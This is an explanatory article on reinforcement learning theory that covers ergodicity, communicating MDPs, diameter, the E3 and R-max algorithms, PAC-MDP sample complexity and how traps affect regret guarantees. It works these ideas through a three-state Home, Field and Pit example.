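# Ergodicity and diameter assumptions in reinforcement learning guarantees

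## What does it mean for an environment to let a learner recover from its mistakes?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, observes what has changed, and should learn to choose actions that bring in a lot of reward over time. Theorists have proved that certain algorithms end up acting almost optimally in environments they initially know nothing about, and have bounded how much reward these algorithms lose while learning. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the agent can find a way back from wherever its actions have taken it. Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, state the assumption as "it is always possible to recover when taking a wrong action once". Elsewhere it has more technical names, chiefly ergodicity, communication and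 finite diameter, which do not all mean the same thing.

The assumption matters because the agent cannot tell a harmful action from a useful one before trying both, so some of its trials will do harm. If the harm is temporary, the agent loses a finite amount of reward and gains information it can use later. Permanent harm may leave it knowing exactly what it did wrong but unable to use that knowledge.

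### The model, with a small example

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite here. For each state and action, it specifies an average reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that this reward and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

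An MDP with three states is enough to show most of what follows.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | wait | 0.5 | Home |
| Home | walk | 0 | Field |
| Field | work | 0.8 | Field |
| Field | return | 0 | Home |
| Field | dig | 0 | Pit |
| Pit | climb | 0 | Home with probability *p*, otherwise Pit |

Take *p* = 0.01 for now, so that an agent in the Pit needs 100 attempts on average to get out.

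The gain of a policy is its average reward per step in the long run:

$$g^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right], \quad \text{starting from state } s.$$

Waiting at Home forever has a gain of 0.5. Walking to Field and working there has a gain of 0.8, which is the optimal gain *g\**. The optimal gain is the same for an agent that starts in the Pit, because a hundred or so wasted steps don't change an average over infinitely many steps.

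The bias picks up what the gain leaves out. It is the total reward that a policy collects from a given starting state after subtracting the gain at every step. Only differences between biases carry meaning: Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, read the difference between two states' biases as the advantage of starting in one of them rather than the other. Under optimal play the biases *h* satisfy one equation per state,

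$$g^{*} + h(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\, h(s') \right].$$

We set *h*(Field) to 0. An agent at Home must spend one step walking, which gives a reward of 0 where working would have given 0.8, so *h*(Home) is −0.8. An agent in the Pit spends an average of 100 steps climbing and then one step walking, all without reward, so *h*(Pit) is −0.8 × 101 = −80.8. The bias span is the difference between the highest and lowest values of *h*, here 80.8.

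Regret measures the learner itself. After *T* steps it is the reward that the optimal gain would have yielded, minus the reward that the learner actually collected:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T g^{*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the learner's average reward approaches the optimum. Some papers define regret relative to the optimal policy's actual rewards under the same random events, instead of *Tg\**. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) proved that the two versions of regret differ by no more than about the square root of *T*, so a bound of that order under one definition also holds under the other.

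*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) shows that expected regret equals, up to a bounded error, the expected sum over all steps of the Bellman gap, which is *g\** + *h*(*s*) minus the immediate reward and the expected bias of the next state. The gap is zero for the right action and positive for a wrong one. In the example, the gap is 0.3 for a step of waiting at Home and 1.6 for a needless return from Field. It is 81.6 for digging once, because the agent loses 0.8 on the digging step and then 80.8 on the way back to Field. A learner that gives up digging after ten tries loses about 816 units of reward. This loss is large but fixed, so its effect on the average reward shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

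All this assumes that the agent learns in one unbroken run. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (Talebi and Maillard, 2018) describes the setting as a single stream of observations without any reset. Many familiar test problems, such as Atari games and the cart-pole balancing task, instead end and start again, and the restart undoes whatever the agent did in the previous round. Without restarts, the agent can recover from a mistake only if the environment itself contains a way back.

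### Five classes of environment

A fixed policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, a random process that moves from state to state. Under that policy, a state is recurrent if the agent, once there, keeps coming back forever, and transient if the visits eventually stop. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent keeps moving among and never leaves. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021), which surveys these definitions, notes that every finite chain has at least one recurrent class. The agent therefore always ends up in one, and types of MDP differ in how much its choices determine which one.

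In an **ergodic** MDP, every policy keeps visiting every state. One example is a machine that is either running or broken. Whatever the operator does, a running machine sometimes breaks down and a broken one sometimes starts again, so no policy can get stuck in either state.

A **unichain** MDP also has a single recurrent class under every policy, but it may have transient states too. The machine becomes an example if we add a third state, "still in its box", that every action leaves and no action returns to.

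In a **communicating** MDP, *some* policy leads from any state to any other. Suppose, for example, that an agent in one of two connected rooms can stay or cross to the other at each step. This MDP is not ergodic, because an agent that always stays sees only one room, but it is communicating, because the agent could reach the other by crossing.

**Weakly communicating** MDPs consist of a communicating set of states plus states that every policy eventually leaves for good. If the two rooms had a porch with a one-way door, and every action on the porch led inside, the agent could never go back to the porch. But it would lose nothing in the long run, since no policy could have stayed there. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that in such an MDP, every policy that gives each action some probability has the same recurrent states and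 the same transient states. The division therefore depends on the environment, not on which of these policies the agent follows.

In a **multichain** MDP, the agent may enter a set of states it can never leave, when other choices would have led elsewhere. For example, a porch might have two one-way doors, each leading to a different sealed room. One room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, so the agent's first choice of door determines its reward in every later step.

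*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) sets out the strict inclusions between these classes. Every ergodic MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every MDP of either kind is weakly communicating. Neither the unichain nor the communicating class contains the other, since the boxed machine is unichain but not communicating, and the two rooms are communicating but not unichain. The general multichain model contains all the others.

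According to Arora and colleagues, the ergodic and communicating conditions differ in whether their definitions say "every" policy or "some" policy. They consider the "every" conditions far too strict. If transitions are deterministic, the unichain condition fails whenever two different states each have an action that leaves the agent in place. Home and Field have such actions. An agent that always waits at Home and always works at Field stays wherever it starts, so its policy has two recurrent classes. With *p* = 0.01, the example is therefore communicating but neither unichain nor ergodic.

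### Two words with several meanings

Theory papers and safety papers use "ergodic" in incompatible senses. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, call an MDP ergodic if any policy reaches every state after enough steps, which is the strong sense given above. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if a *suitable* policy leads from any state to any other. Theorists call this property communicating. Moldovan and Abbeel describe it informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and their standard counterexample is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

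The mismatch can mislead readers in both directions. A theory paper that drops the ergodicity assumption usually assumes a communicating MDP instead, where every mistake is still reversible. When Moldovan and Abbeel object that ergodicity rarely holds in practice, they mean the weaker property, which makes their objection much more serious than if they meant the stronger one. The Home, Field and Pit example with *p* = 0.01 is ergodic by their definition but not by Jaksch and colleagues' definition. Some authors add a further requirement to the strong sense. Boone, for example, calls a policy ergodic only if its chain is also aperiodic, meaning that returns to a state do not follow a fixed rhythm such as every second step.

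"Multichain" is also ambiguous. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish a strict sense, in which at least one policy has two or more recurrent classes, from a loose sense, which includes any MDP. The example is multichain in the strict sense even when the Pit has an exit, because the policy that waits at Home and works at Field has more than one recurrent class. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses the loose sense and allows "one or more" recurrent classes, so every weakly communicating MDP also counts as multichain. For recovery, the important distinction is whether an MDP is at least weakly communicating.

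### The diameter

Being communicating is a yes-or-no property. Jaksch and colleagues turned it into a number. Let *T*(*s′* | π, *s*) be the first step at which an agent that starts in *s* and follows policy π reaches *s′*. The diameter of the MDP is

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,T(s' \mid \pi, s)\,\right].$$

The diameter is the expected number of steps in the longest trip from one state to another, when each trip follows the policy that makes it fastest on average. In the example, Home to Field takes one step and Home to Pit takes two. The longest trip is from Pit to Field, with 100 expected steps of climbing and one of walking, so the diameter is 101.

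The minimum inside the formula lets each journey have its own policy. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) lists two stricter measures from earlier work. The first uses the worst policy for each journey, and the second requires a single optimal policy to make all the journeys. Both are infinite in the example, the first because an agent that waits at Home never reaches Field, and the second because the optimal policy works at Field forever and never goes Home.

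The diameter is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. If no policy can get from *s* to *s′*, the expected travel time for that pair is infinite. Conversely, suppose that every pair of states is connected by some policy, and let the agent choose its actions at random. From any state, some route reaches the target in at most *S* steps, where *S* is the number of states, and the random agent has a positive probability of following it. Let *q* be the smallest such probability over all starting states. Every *S* steps, the agent has a probability of at least *q* of reaching the target, so its expected travel time is at most *S*/*q*, and the best policy is at least as fast. Boone states a related equivalence, that the diameter is finite if and only if every policy that gives each action a positive probability visits every state infinitely often.

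Jaksch and colleagues point out that a finite diameter can still be arbitrarily large, since one state that is hard to reach is enough. A careless agent can also earn far less than the optimum even when there is always a way back. In the example, an agent that picks uniformly at random among the available actions spends about 93% of its time in the Pit and earns about 0.017 per step, compared with the optimal 0.8.

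Conversely, an environment can have an infinite diameter without being dangerous. Fruit and colleagues observe that designers often include states that the agent could never reach. In the video game Breakout, the possible images include a wall with a single hole in its middle, but no sequence of play leads there from an intact wall. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the usual state space includes a car at the far left edge moving right at full speed, which is physically impossible. Such states make the diameter infinite, but trying to reach them does the agent no lasting harm. The danger comes from states that are easy to enter and impossible to leave.

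### Closing the exit

Bartlett and Tewari relate bias span to diameter by proving that the bias of one state can exceed that of another by at most the optimal gain times the expected travel time from the worse state to the better one. An agent in the worse state can always travel to the better one and play optimally from there, and with non-negative rewards it gives up at most the optimal gain for each step it travels. In the example, the agent receives no reward on the way, so the span equals the bound, 0.8 × 101 = 80.8. If each attempt to climb gave a reward of 0.7, the diameter would still be 101 but the span would drop to 10.8. Some later regret bounds make use of this difference.

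As *p* falls, the diameter, 1 + 1/*p*, grows. So do the span, which is 0.8 times the diameter, and the reward lost to a single dig, which is 0.8 more than the span.

| *p* | Diameter | Bias span | Expected cost of digging once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 800.8 | 801.6 |

Both quantities grow without limit as *p* approaches 0. For every positive *p*, however small, the MDP is communicating and its optimal gain is 0.8 from every state. Knowing that an MDP is communicating therefore tells us little about any run of realistic length. If *p* is one in a million, an agent that falls into the Pit has roughly a one in ten chance of getting out within 100,000 steps.

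At *p* = 0, the Pit becomes a trap, a state that the agent cannot leave and from which the best achievable reward is lower than before the fall. The diameter is therefore infinite. The MDP is not even weakly communicating, because that would require every policy to eventually leave Home and Field for good, and an agent can work at Field forever. The optimal gain now depends on the agent's state, and is 0.8 at Home or Field and 0 in the Pit. The bias no longer reflects the loss from falling, because it is measured relative to each state's own gain, which is already lower in the Pit. After a fall, regret measured from Home grows by 0.8 per step forever, which is why Bartlett and Tewari restrict their guarantees to weakly communicating MDPs.

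Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, draw the line between reversible and irreversible environments in the same place, and consider the irreversible kind pervasive in real systems. A robot that descends a steep slope may be unable to climb back up. The mathematics of optimal behaviour in such an environment is well understood when the transition probabilities are known. It takes two nested equations in place of one. The first is

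$$g^{*}(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\, g^{*}(s'),$$

and it keeps only those actions that preserve the best attainable gain. At Field, "work" and "return" pass, since both lead to states with a gain of 0.8, and "dig" fails. The second equation then chooses among the actions that remain. A planner who has the table of transitions can thus strike out "dig" before taking a single step. A learner that arrives at Field for the first time has no such table, and without outside information the only way to find out where "dig" leads is to dig.

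## How do E3 and R-max guarantee near-optimal behaviour in polynomial time?

When outcomes are random, an agent has to try an action many times to estimate where the action leads, so it has to return to the same state many times. Early convergence proofs assumed that it would. For example, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience, finds the optimal values if the agent visits every state infinitely often. That result does not give a number of steps after which the agent performs well.

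In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the first polynomial bound on the number of steps an agent needs to reach near-optimal behaviour when it learns in one unbroken run. A polynomial bound grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states and of the other quantities that make a problem hard. Their algorithm is called E3, for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". Claude-Nicolas Fiechter had earlier obtained a polynomial bound, but only for an agent that could return to a start state at any time.

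### The target: policies that pay off within *T* steps

Some policies take a long time to reach high rewards. In an example from Kearns and Singh, an agent receives nothing in its first state and has a small probability Δ at each step of moving to a second state, where it receives a high reward forever. The gain is high, but even a perfectly informed agent waits about 1/Δ steps on average for the first reward. A fair guarantee therefore has to allow the learner at least as much time as the policy it is compared with needs to approach its gain.

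Let $g^{\pi}_{T}(s)$ be the expected average reward of policy π over its first *T* steps from state *s*. The ε-return mixing time of π is the smallest *T* such that

$$\left| g^{\pi}_{T'}(s) - g^{\pi}(s) \right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } T' \ge T \text{ and every state } s .$$

After that many steps, the average reward stays within ε of the gain, wherever the agent started. This is weaker than ordinary mixing, which requires the distribution over states to settle and not just the reward. The learner's target is the best gain among policies that mix within *T* steps, with each policy judged from its worst starting state:

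$$\text{opt}(T,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi \text{ mixing within } T} \; \min_{s} \; g^{\pi}(s) .$$

Kearns and Singh first prove their theorem for unichain MDPs, where a policy's gain is the same from every state, so the minimum makes no difference. They add the minimum to cover all other MDPs.

In the example of Home, Field and Pit, with *p* = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the policy of walking to Field and working there has a mixing time of about 808 steps. An agent that starts in the Pit loses about 80.8 units of reward, and it takes 808 steps for that loss to average out to 0.1 per step. Waiting at Home has a mixing time of about 500 steps. The target is therefore 0 for *T* below about 500, then 0.5 until *T* reaches 808, and 0.8 from there on. With *p* = 0.001, the last threshold rises to about 8,000. A slow return from the Pit therefore affects the guarantee through *T*, much as it affects the diameter.

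### E3 step by step

E3 begins with **balanced wandering**. The agent takes an arbitrary action in a state it has never visited, and otherwise takes the action it has tried least often in that state. It records the rewards and the next states.

A state becomes **known** once the agent has tried each of its actions often enough to estimate their effects accurately. In the average-reward case, the required number of trials is

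$$m_{\text{known}} = O\!\left( \left( \frac{S\,T\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon} \right)^{4} \text{Var}_{\max} \log\frac{1}{\delta} \right),$$

where *S* is the number of states, *R*max the largest mean reward, Varmax the largest variance of the rewards, and δ the permitted probability of failure. The agent cannot wander forever without making some state known, because a finite number of states must share all the visits.

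E3 builds a partial model from the known states. Transitions between known states keep their estimated probabilities. Every transition to an unknown state leads instead to a single artificial state, here called Elsewhere, where the agent stays forever and earns no reward.

The **simulation lemma** justifies planning in this model. If every estimated probability and mean reward is within α of its true value, with α of order (ε/(*STR*max))², then the *T*-step average reward of each relevant policy differs by at most ε between the model and the environment. The proof treats rare and common transitions separately. An agent has little chance of making any very rare transition in *T* steps, so errors in estimating those transitions hardly affect the average. For common transitions, an error of α is a small fraction of the true probability and stays small when compounded over *T* steps. Estimating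 a probability to within α takes about 1/α² trials, which gives the fourth power in *m*known.

The **explore-or-exploit lemma** then ensures that the partial model is always useful. Take any known state and any α between 0 and 1. At least one of two plans must exist:

- a plan that stays among the known states and has a *T*-step average reward within α of the best possible from that state, or
- a plan that reaches an unknown state within *T* steps with probability of at least α/*R*max.

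The proof divides the possible paths of the best *T*-step policy in the real environment into those that stay among known states and those that leave. If the contribution from paths that stay is more than α below the policy's full average reward, the paths that leave must contribute at least α. No path can average more than *R*max, so the paths that leave must have a total probability of at least α/*R*max.

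On reaching a known state, E3 first computes the most rewarding *T*-step plan in the model. If the predicted average reward is within ε/2 of the target, the agent follows this plan for *T* steps. Otherwise, E3 sets the reward of Elsewhere to *R*max and all other rewards to 0, and computes a new plan. By following the new plan, the agent has a probability of at least ε/(2*R*max) of reaching an unknown state, where it resumes balanced wandering. With ε = 0.1 and *R*max = 1, this probability is at least 5% per attempt.

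The number of exploration attempts is limited because every state is known after at most *S* × *m*known steps of balanced wandering. With high probability, the agent takes that many steps within about (*R*max/ε) × *S* × *m*known attempts, up to a logarithmic factor. It then exploits for long enough that the low rewards from exploration hardly affect its average reward.

This version of E3 requires the target and *T* as inputs, but Kearns and Singh remove both requirements. Without the target, the agent computes the exploration plan first and follows it whenever its chance of success is high enough, so it explores every state it can reach in reasonable time before it exploits anything. For practical use, Kearns and Singh suggest a schedule in which the agent explores less and less often. Without *T*, the agent runs the algorithm for *T* = 1, then *T* = 2, and so on.

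### Where the learner ends up

The main theorem has two parts. The first, for average reward, guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ, E3 earns an actual average reward above opt(*T*, ε) − ε after a number of steps polynomial in *S*, *T*, 1/ε, 1/δ and *R*max. In a unichain MDP, the learner's state at the end of this period does not matter.

In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) say that E3 assumes irreducibility, which is ergodicity in the strict sense. But Kearns and Singh assume only the weaker unichain condition in their journal article.

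The **discounted case** uses a different measure of success. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts only γ*ᵗ* times its amount, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value *V*^π(*s*) is the expected discounted total from state *s* under policy π, and *V*\*(*s*) is the highest such value. Rewards much further away than 1/(1 − γ) steps hardly count, so this horizon replaces the mixing time. After a number of steps polynomial in *S*, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε, 1/δ and *R*max, E3 halts in some state *i* and outputs a policy π̂ which, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

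$$V^{\hat{\pi}}(i) \ge V^{*}(i) - \varepsilon .$$

The discounted guarantee covers only the state *i* in which the learner halts. Kearns and Singh settle for this because discounting gives the early steps the most weight, so later success cannot make up for what they call "youthful mistakes". In a long-run average, the effect of those mistakes eventually becomes negligible. The discounted theorem holds for every finite MDP, including those with traps.

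Kearns and Singh also offer an alternative to the worst-start target for average reward in MDPs that are not unichain. The algorithm need only return a policy that is near-optimal from the agent's current state, as in the discounted theorem.

Suppose we seal the Pit by setting *p* = 0 and start E3 at Home. Balanced wandering tries every action in a state once before repeating any, so the agent digs by its seventh step and stays in the Pit forever. Both parts of the theorem still hold. Every policy earns 0 from the Pit, so the worst-start target is 0, and the agent meets it. In the discounted case, the agent halts in the Pit and outputs "climb", which is optimal there because it is the only action. Sealing the Pit also shortens the optimal policy's mixing time from 808 steps to 8, because an agent that starts in the Pit now has a long-run average reward of 0, which it earns from the first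 step.

### R-max: one plan instead of two

Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted an algorithm that would also work in games against an opponent. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one action. An opponent can influence which states the agent reaches, and might block an explicit attempt to explore. In their algorithm, R-max, the agent therefore never decides whether to explore or exploit.

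R-max tracks state-action pairs, such as "dig at Field", instead of whole states. Its model also contains an artificial state, which gives the maximum reward *R*max at every step, whereas Elsewhere gives no reward when E3 plans to exploit. At the start, every action in every state of the model leads to R-max's artificial state. The agent computes the best *T*-step plan in this model and follows it until *T* steps have passed or a pair has become known. When a pair becomes known, the agent replaces its artificial transition with the observed transition frequencies and plans again.

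R-max relies on an "implicit" explore-or-exploit lemma. For any α between 0 and 1, the agent's plan either earns an average reward within α of the target in the real environment or, with probability at least α/*R*max, tries an unknown pair within *T* steps. The model can only overestimate rewards, so the plan's value in the model is at least the true optimum. The model and the environment differ only on paths that include an unknown pair, and by at most *R*max on each such path. If the plan rarely reaches an unknown pair, its real value is therefore close to its predicted value, and so near-optimal. Since there are only a limited number of pairs to learn about, R-max comes within 2ε of the target in polynomial time, with probability at least 1 − δ.

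The example shows how persistent this makes the agent. Suppose that *p* = 0.01, *T* = 808 and ε = 0.1, and that the agent knows only that no reward exceeds 1. Over 808 steps, working at Field yields 646.4. While digging remains unknown, the agent estimates that it will yield at least 807, even after seeing that the dig itself gives no reward. The agent therefore keeps digging, actually losing 81.6 in reward each time, until it has data on enough digs. Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula sets that number at roughly (4*STR*max/ε)³, or about 900 trillion here. They doubt that bounds of this kind will be useful in practice, and Kearns and Singh say the same of theirs. R-max's estimate for the first dig is just as high when the Pit has no exit.

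Like Kearns and Singh, Brafman and Tennenholtz judge each policy from its worst starting state, and they argue that no other choice is reasonable. If the wrong action leads to a much worse state, a learner without prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right action. It can learn to act well only in states it visits often enough to compare actions. They conclude that their results are mainly of interest for irreducible environments, although the proof does not require irreducibility.

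### Counting the bad steps

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many of an agent's steps go to exploring instead of exploiting. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, adopt Kakade's formal definition. Let $\mathcal{A}_t$ be the algorithm's policy at time *t*, including the way it will change with further experience, and let *s*ₜ be the agent's state at that time. The **sample complexity of exploration** is the number of steps on which this policy is worse than optimal by more than ε:

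$$N_{\varepsilon} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^{*}(s_t) - \varepsilon \,\right],$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. An algorithm is **PAC-MDP** ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\!\left[\, N_{\varepsilon} \le \text{poly}\!\left(S, A, \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}, \tfrac{1}{\delta}, \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) \right] \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

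where *A* is the number of actions. Strehl and colleagues add the word "efficient" if the memory and the computation per step are polynomial too. Unlike E3 in the discounted case, the agent never has to halt. The bad steps may come at any time, and there is no limit on how bad each one is.

For R-max with rewards between 0 and 1, Strehl and colleagues proved a bound of

$$\tilde{O}\!\left( \frac{S^{2}A}{\varepsilon^{3}(1-\gamma)^{6}} \right),$$

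where the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. We can reconstruct it in three steps:

1. A pair becomes known after *m* visits, where *m* is about *S*/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). There are *SA* pairs, so the agent can try an unknown pair at most *SAm* times.
2. Whenever the agent's policy is more than ε below the optimum, it has a probability of order ε(1 − γ) of trying an unknown pair within the next 1/(1 − γ) steps or so. This is the explore-or-exploit argument again, with discounted values in place of averages.
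3. Each of the *SAm* visits to unknown pairs can therefore account for about 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) bad steps. Multiplying the two numbers gives the bound.

The sixth power is costly. Doubling the horizon 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the bound by 64.

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, showed how many bad steps are unavoidable. For any learning algorithm, there is an MDP in which, with probability at least δ, the number of bad steps is at least

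$$\frac{c_1\, S A}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{3}} \log\frac{c_2}{\delta},$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. The R-max bound is larger by a factor of about *S*/(ε(1 − γ)³), again ignoring logarithms. Lattimore and Hutter also proved an upper bound that matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It applies to a different optimistic algorithm, and only when each action has at most two possible next states.

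Their hard MDP has a decision state from which every action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action that is slightly more likely to reach the good state. The agent stays in the good or bad state for a long time, but eventually it leaves and faces the same decision again. Before each decision it also spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps in a waiting state, where its actions have no effect. If its policy would choose wrongly at the end of the wait, every waiting step counts as bad, which adds the third factor of 1/(1 − γ). This MDP is hard because the agent needs many trials to detect a small difference in probability, but it can always get another trial. Strehl and colleagues used a similar design for an earlier and smaller lower bound, in which the agent returns to a randomly chosen decision state after every choice.

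### Coming back *m* times

Both algorithms treat a pair or a state as known only after repeated visits. With *p* = 0.01, an agent that digs at Field needs about 102 steps to get back and dig again, so *m* digs take about 102*m* steps. With the Pit sealed, the count for "dig at Field" stops at one, and the pair never becomes known.

The proofs still hold in this case. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the environment may prevent later visits to a pair, but the statistical bounds still apply to the visits that occur. The counting argument needs only an upper limit on visits to unknown pairs, and an agent that cannot return makes fewer of them. The explore-or-exploit lemma also does not require the agent to reach every unknown pair. If the agent cannot reach any from its current state, the lemma implies that the pairs it already knows contain a near-optimal plan *from that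 state*.

Recoverability therefore affects how useful the guarantee is, even where the proof does not require it. In a communicating MDP, the best long-run average from the agent's current state is also the best from its first state, so a learner that does well from its current state has lost nothing permanently. Discounting breaks this link even when a way back exists, because reward far beyond the horizon adds almost nothing to *V*\*(*s*ₜ). The R-max bound contains neither a mixing time nor a diameter, which Strehl and colleagues list among its advantages. The bound is the same whether escaping the Pit takes 100 steps, takes a million steps or is impossible, because at each step the definition compares the agent only with what it can still achieve from its current state.

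## Can an agent meet a PAC-MDP guarantee after falling into a trap?

An agent can meet a PAC-MDP guarantee even after falling into a trap. The PAC-MDP definition counts the steps on which the agent's policy falls more than ε short of *V*\*(*s*ₜ), the best expected discounted reward from the agent's current state. This value is low inside a trap, and an agent that achieves it adds no more steps to the count.

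### Seven errors in a million steps

In the Home, Field and Pit example, setting *p* = 0 seals the Pit. Suppose an agent starts at Home and runs for *T* = 1,000,000 steps with γ = 0.99. At Field, an informed agent would work forever, so *V*\*(Field) = 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80. At Home, the first reward comes one step later, so *V*\*(Home) = 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. The sealed Pit never yields reward, so *V*\*(Pit) = 0.

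Suppose the agent begins with balanced wandering, as E3 does. One possible sequence of actions is wait, walk, work, return, wait, walk, dig. The agent collects 1.8 units of reward in these seven steps and nothing in the remaining 999,993 steps.

Let ε = 1. Under the definition, the value of the agent's policy accounts for how the policy will change, so the coming fall lowers that value from the start. On step 1 the policy is worth about 1.8, and the optimum is 79.2. The gap is at least 77 on each of the first seven steps, which exceeds ε, so all seven count as errors. From step 8 on, the policy and the optimum are both worth 0. The error count therefore stays at seven, while average-reward regret, measured from Home, reaches 800,000 − 1.8, or about 799,998.

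An agent that waits at Home for the whole run collects 500,000 units of reward and has a regret of 300,000. But its policy is worth 50 in a state where 79.2 is available, so it makes an error on each of the million steps. The agent in the Pit is far better by the PAC-MDP count, because the count measures only missed opportunities to improve, and the waiting agent could still improve by walking to Field.

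### Regret along the agent's own path

Counting errors ignores their size. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proposed a measure that includes it, called γ-regret:

$$\text{Regret}_{\gamma}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ (1-\gamma)\, V^{*}(s_t) - r_t \right].$$

Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ converts it to a reward per step. At Field, this gives 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, the reward for working.

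They were motivated by the length of the run. In their example, a corridor of *N* states joins two regions, and the agent loses one unit of reward in each corridor state. The agent starts in a region with rewards between 0 and 1, and the other region has rewards between 2 and 3. If the agent has at most *N* steps, it should stay where it is, but ordinary regret compares it with a policy that has already crossed. In γ-regret, γ determines how far into the future the comparison extends.

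He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, use a closely related sum, which compares the optimum with the value of the agent's policy instead of its immediate reward:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ V^{*}(s_t) - V^{\pi}_{t}(s_t) \right].$$

For large *T*, they proved an upper bound of order √(*SAT*)/(1 − γ)^1.5 and a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. In Liu and Su's units, this rate is √(*SAT*/(1 − γ)). Neither expression contains a diameter, a bias span or a mixing time. In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) explain that γ-regret can grow more slowly than *T* without the structural assumptions that average-reward regret needs, because the benchmark follows the agent's own trajectory.

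In the example, the agent that digs has a γ-regret of about 3.8. The dig contributes 0.8, the same as any other step at Field that brings no reward, and each step in the Pit contributes 0. The sum used by He et al. includes the future reward the agent loses, so the dig contributes 80 and the total is about 551. Both sums stop growing once the agent is in the Pit.

He and colleagues note in a remark beside their definition that an agent without restarts may enter bad states in its first few steps and remain stuck there. Neither a regret bound of this kind nor a bound on the number of errors therefore ensures that the agent learns a good policy. They call this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

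Discounting is not the cause, however. Liu and Su show that as γ approaches 1, γ-regret approaches

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ g^{*}(s_t) - r_t \right],$$

where *g\**(*s*ₜ) is the optimal gain from the agent's current state. The agent in the Pit still scores only 3.8, because the optimal gain there is 0. Ordinary regret keeps the gain from Home as its benchmark throughout the run, and that choice alone accounts for the other 799,994 units. In a weakly communicating MDP the optimal gain is the same from every state, so the two sums are equal.

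| Measure | Agent that digs on step 7 | Agent that waits at Home |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1.8 | 500,000 |
| PAC-MDP errors, ε = 1 | 7 | 1,000,000 |
| γ-regret | 3.8 | 292,000 |
| Sum of value gaps | 551 | 29,200,000 |
| Regret against the gain from the current state | 3.8 | 300,000 |
| Regret against the gain from Home | 799,998 | 300,000 |

### Optimal in the limit

A similar benchmark appears in work on far more general environments, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history and no situation need ever recur. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for such settings. Let *h*₍<ₜ₎ be everything that has happened before step *t*, and scale discounted values to lie between 0 and 1. A policy π is **strongly asymptotically optimal** for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class,

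$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \left[ V^{*}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \right] = 0 .$$

It is **weakly asymptotically optimal** if only the average gap has to vanish:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} \left[ V^{*}(h_{<k}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<k}) \right] = 0 .$$

In random environments, both limits must hold with probability 1. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference with two levers, one that yields a reward two thirds of the time and another that does so one third of the time. Under the strong standard, the probability of choosing the better lever must approach 1, while under the weak standard the agent may keep choosing the worse lever forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it does so approaches zero.

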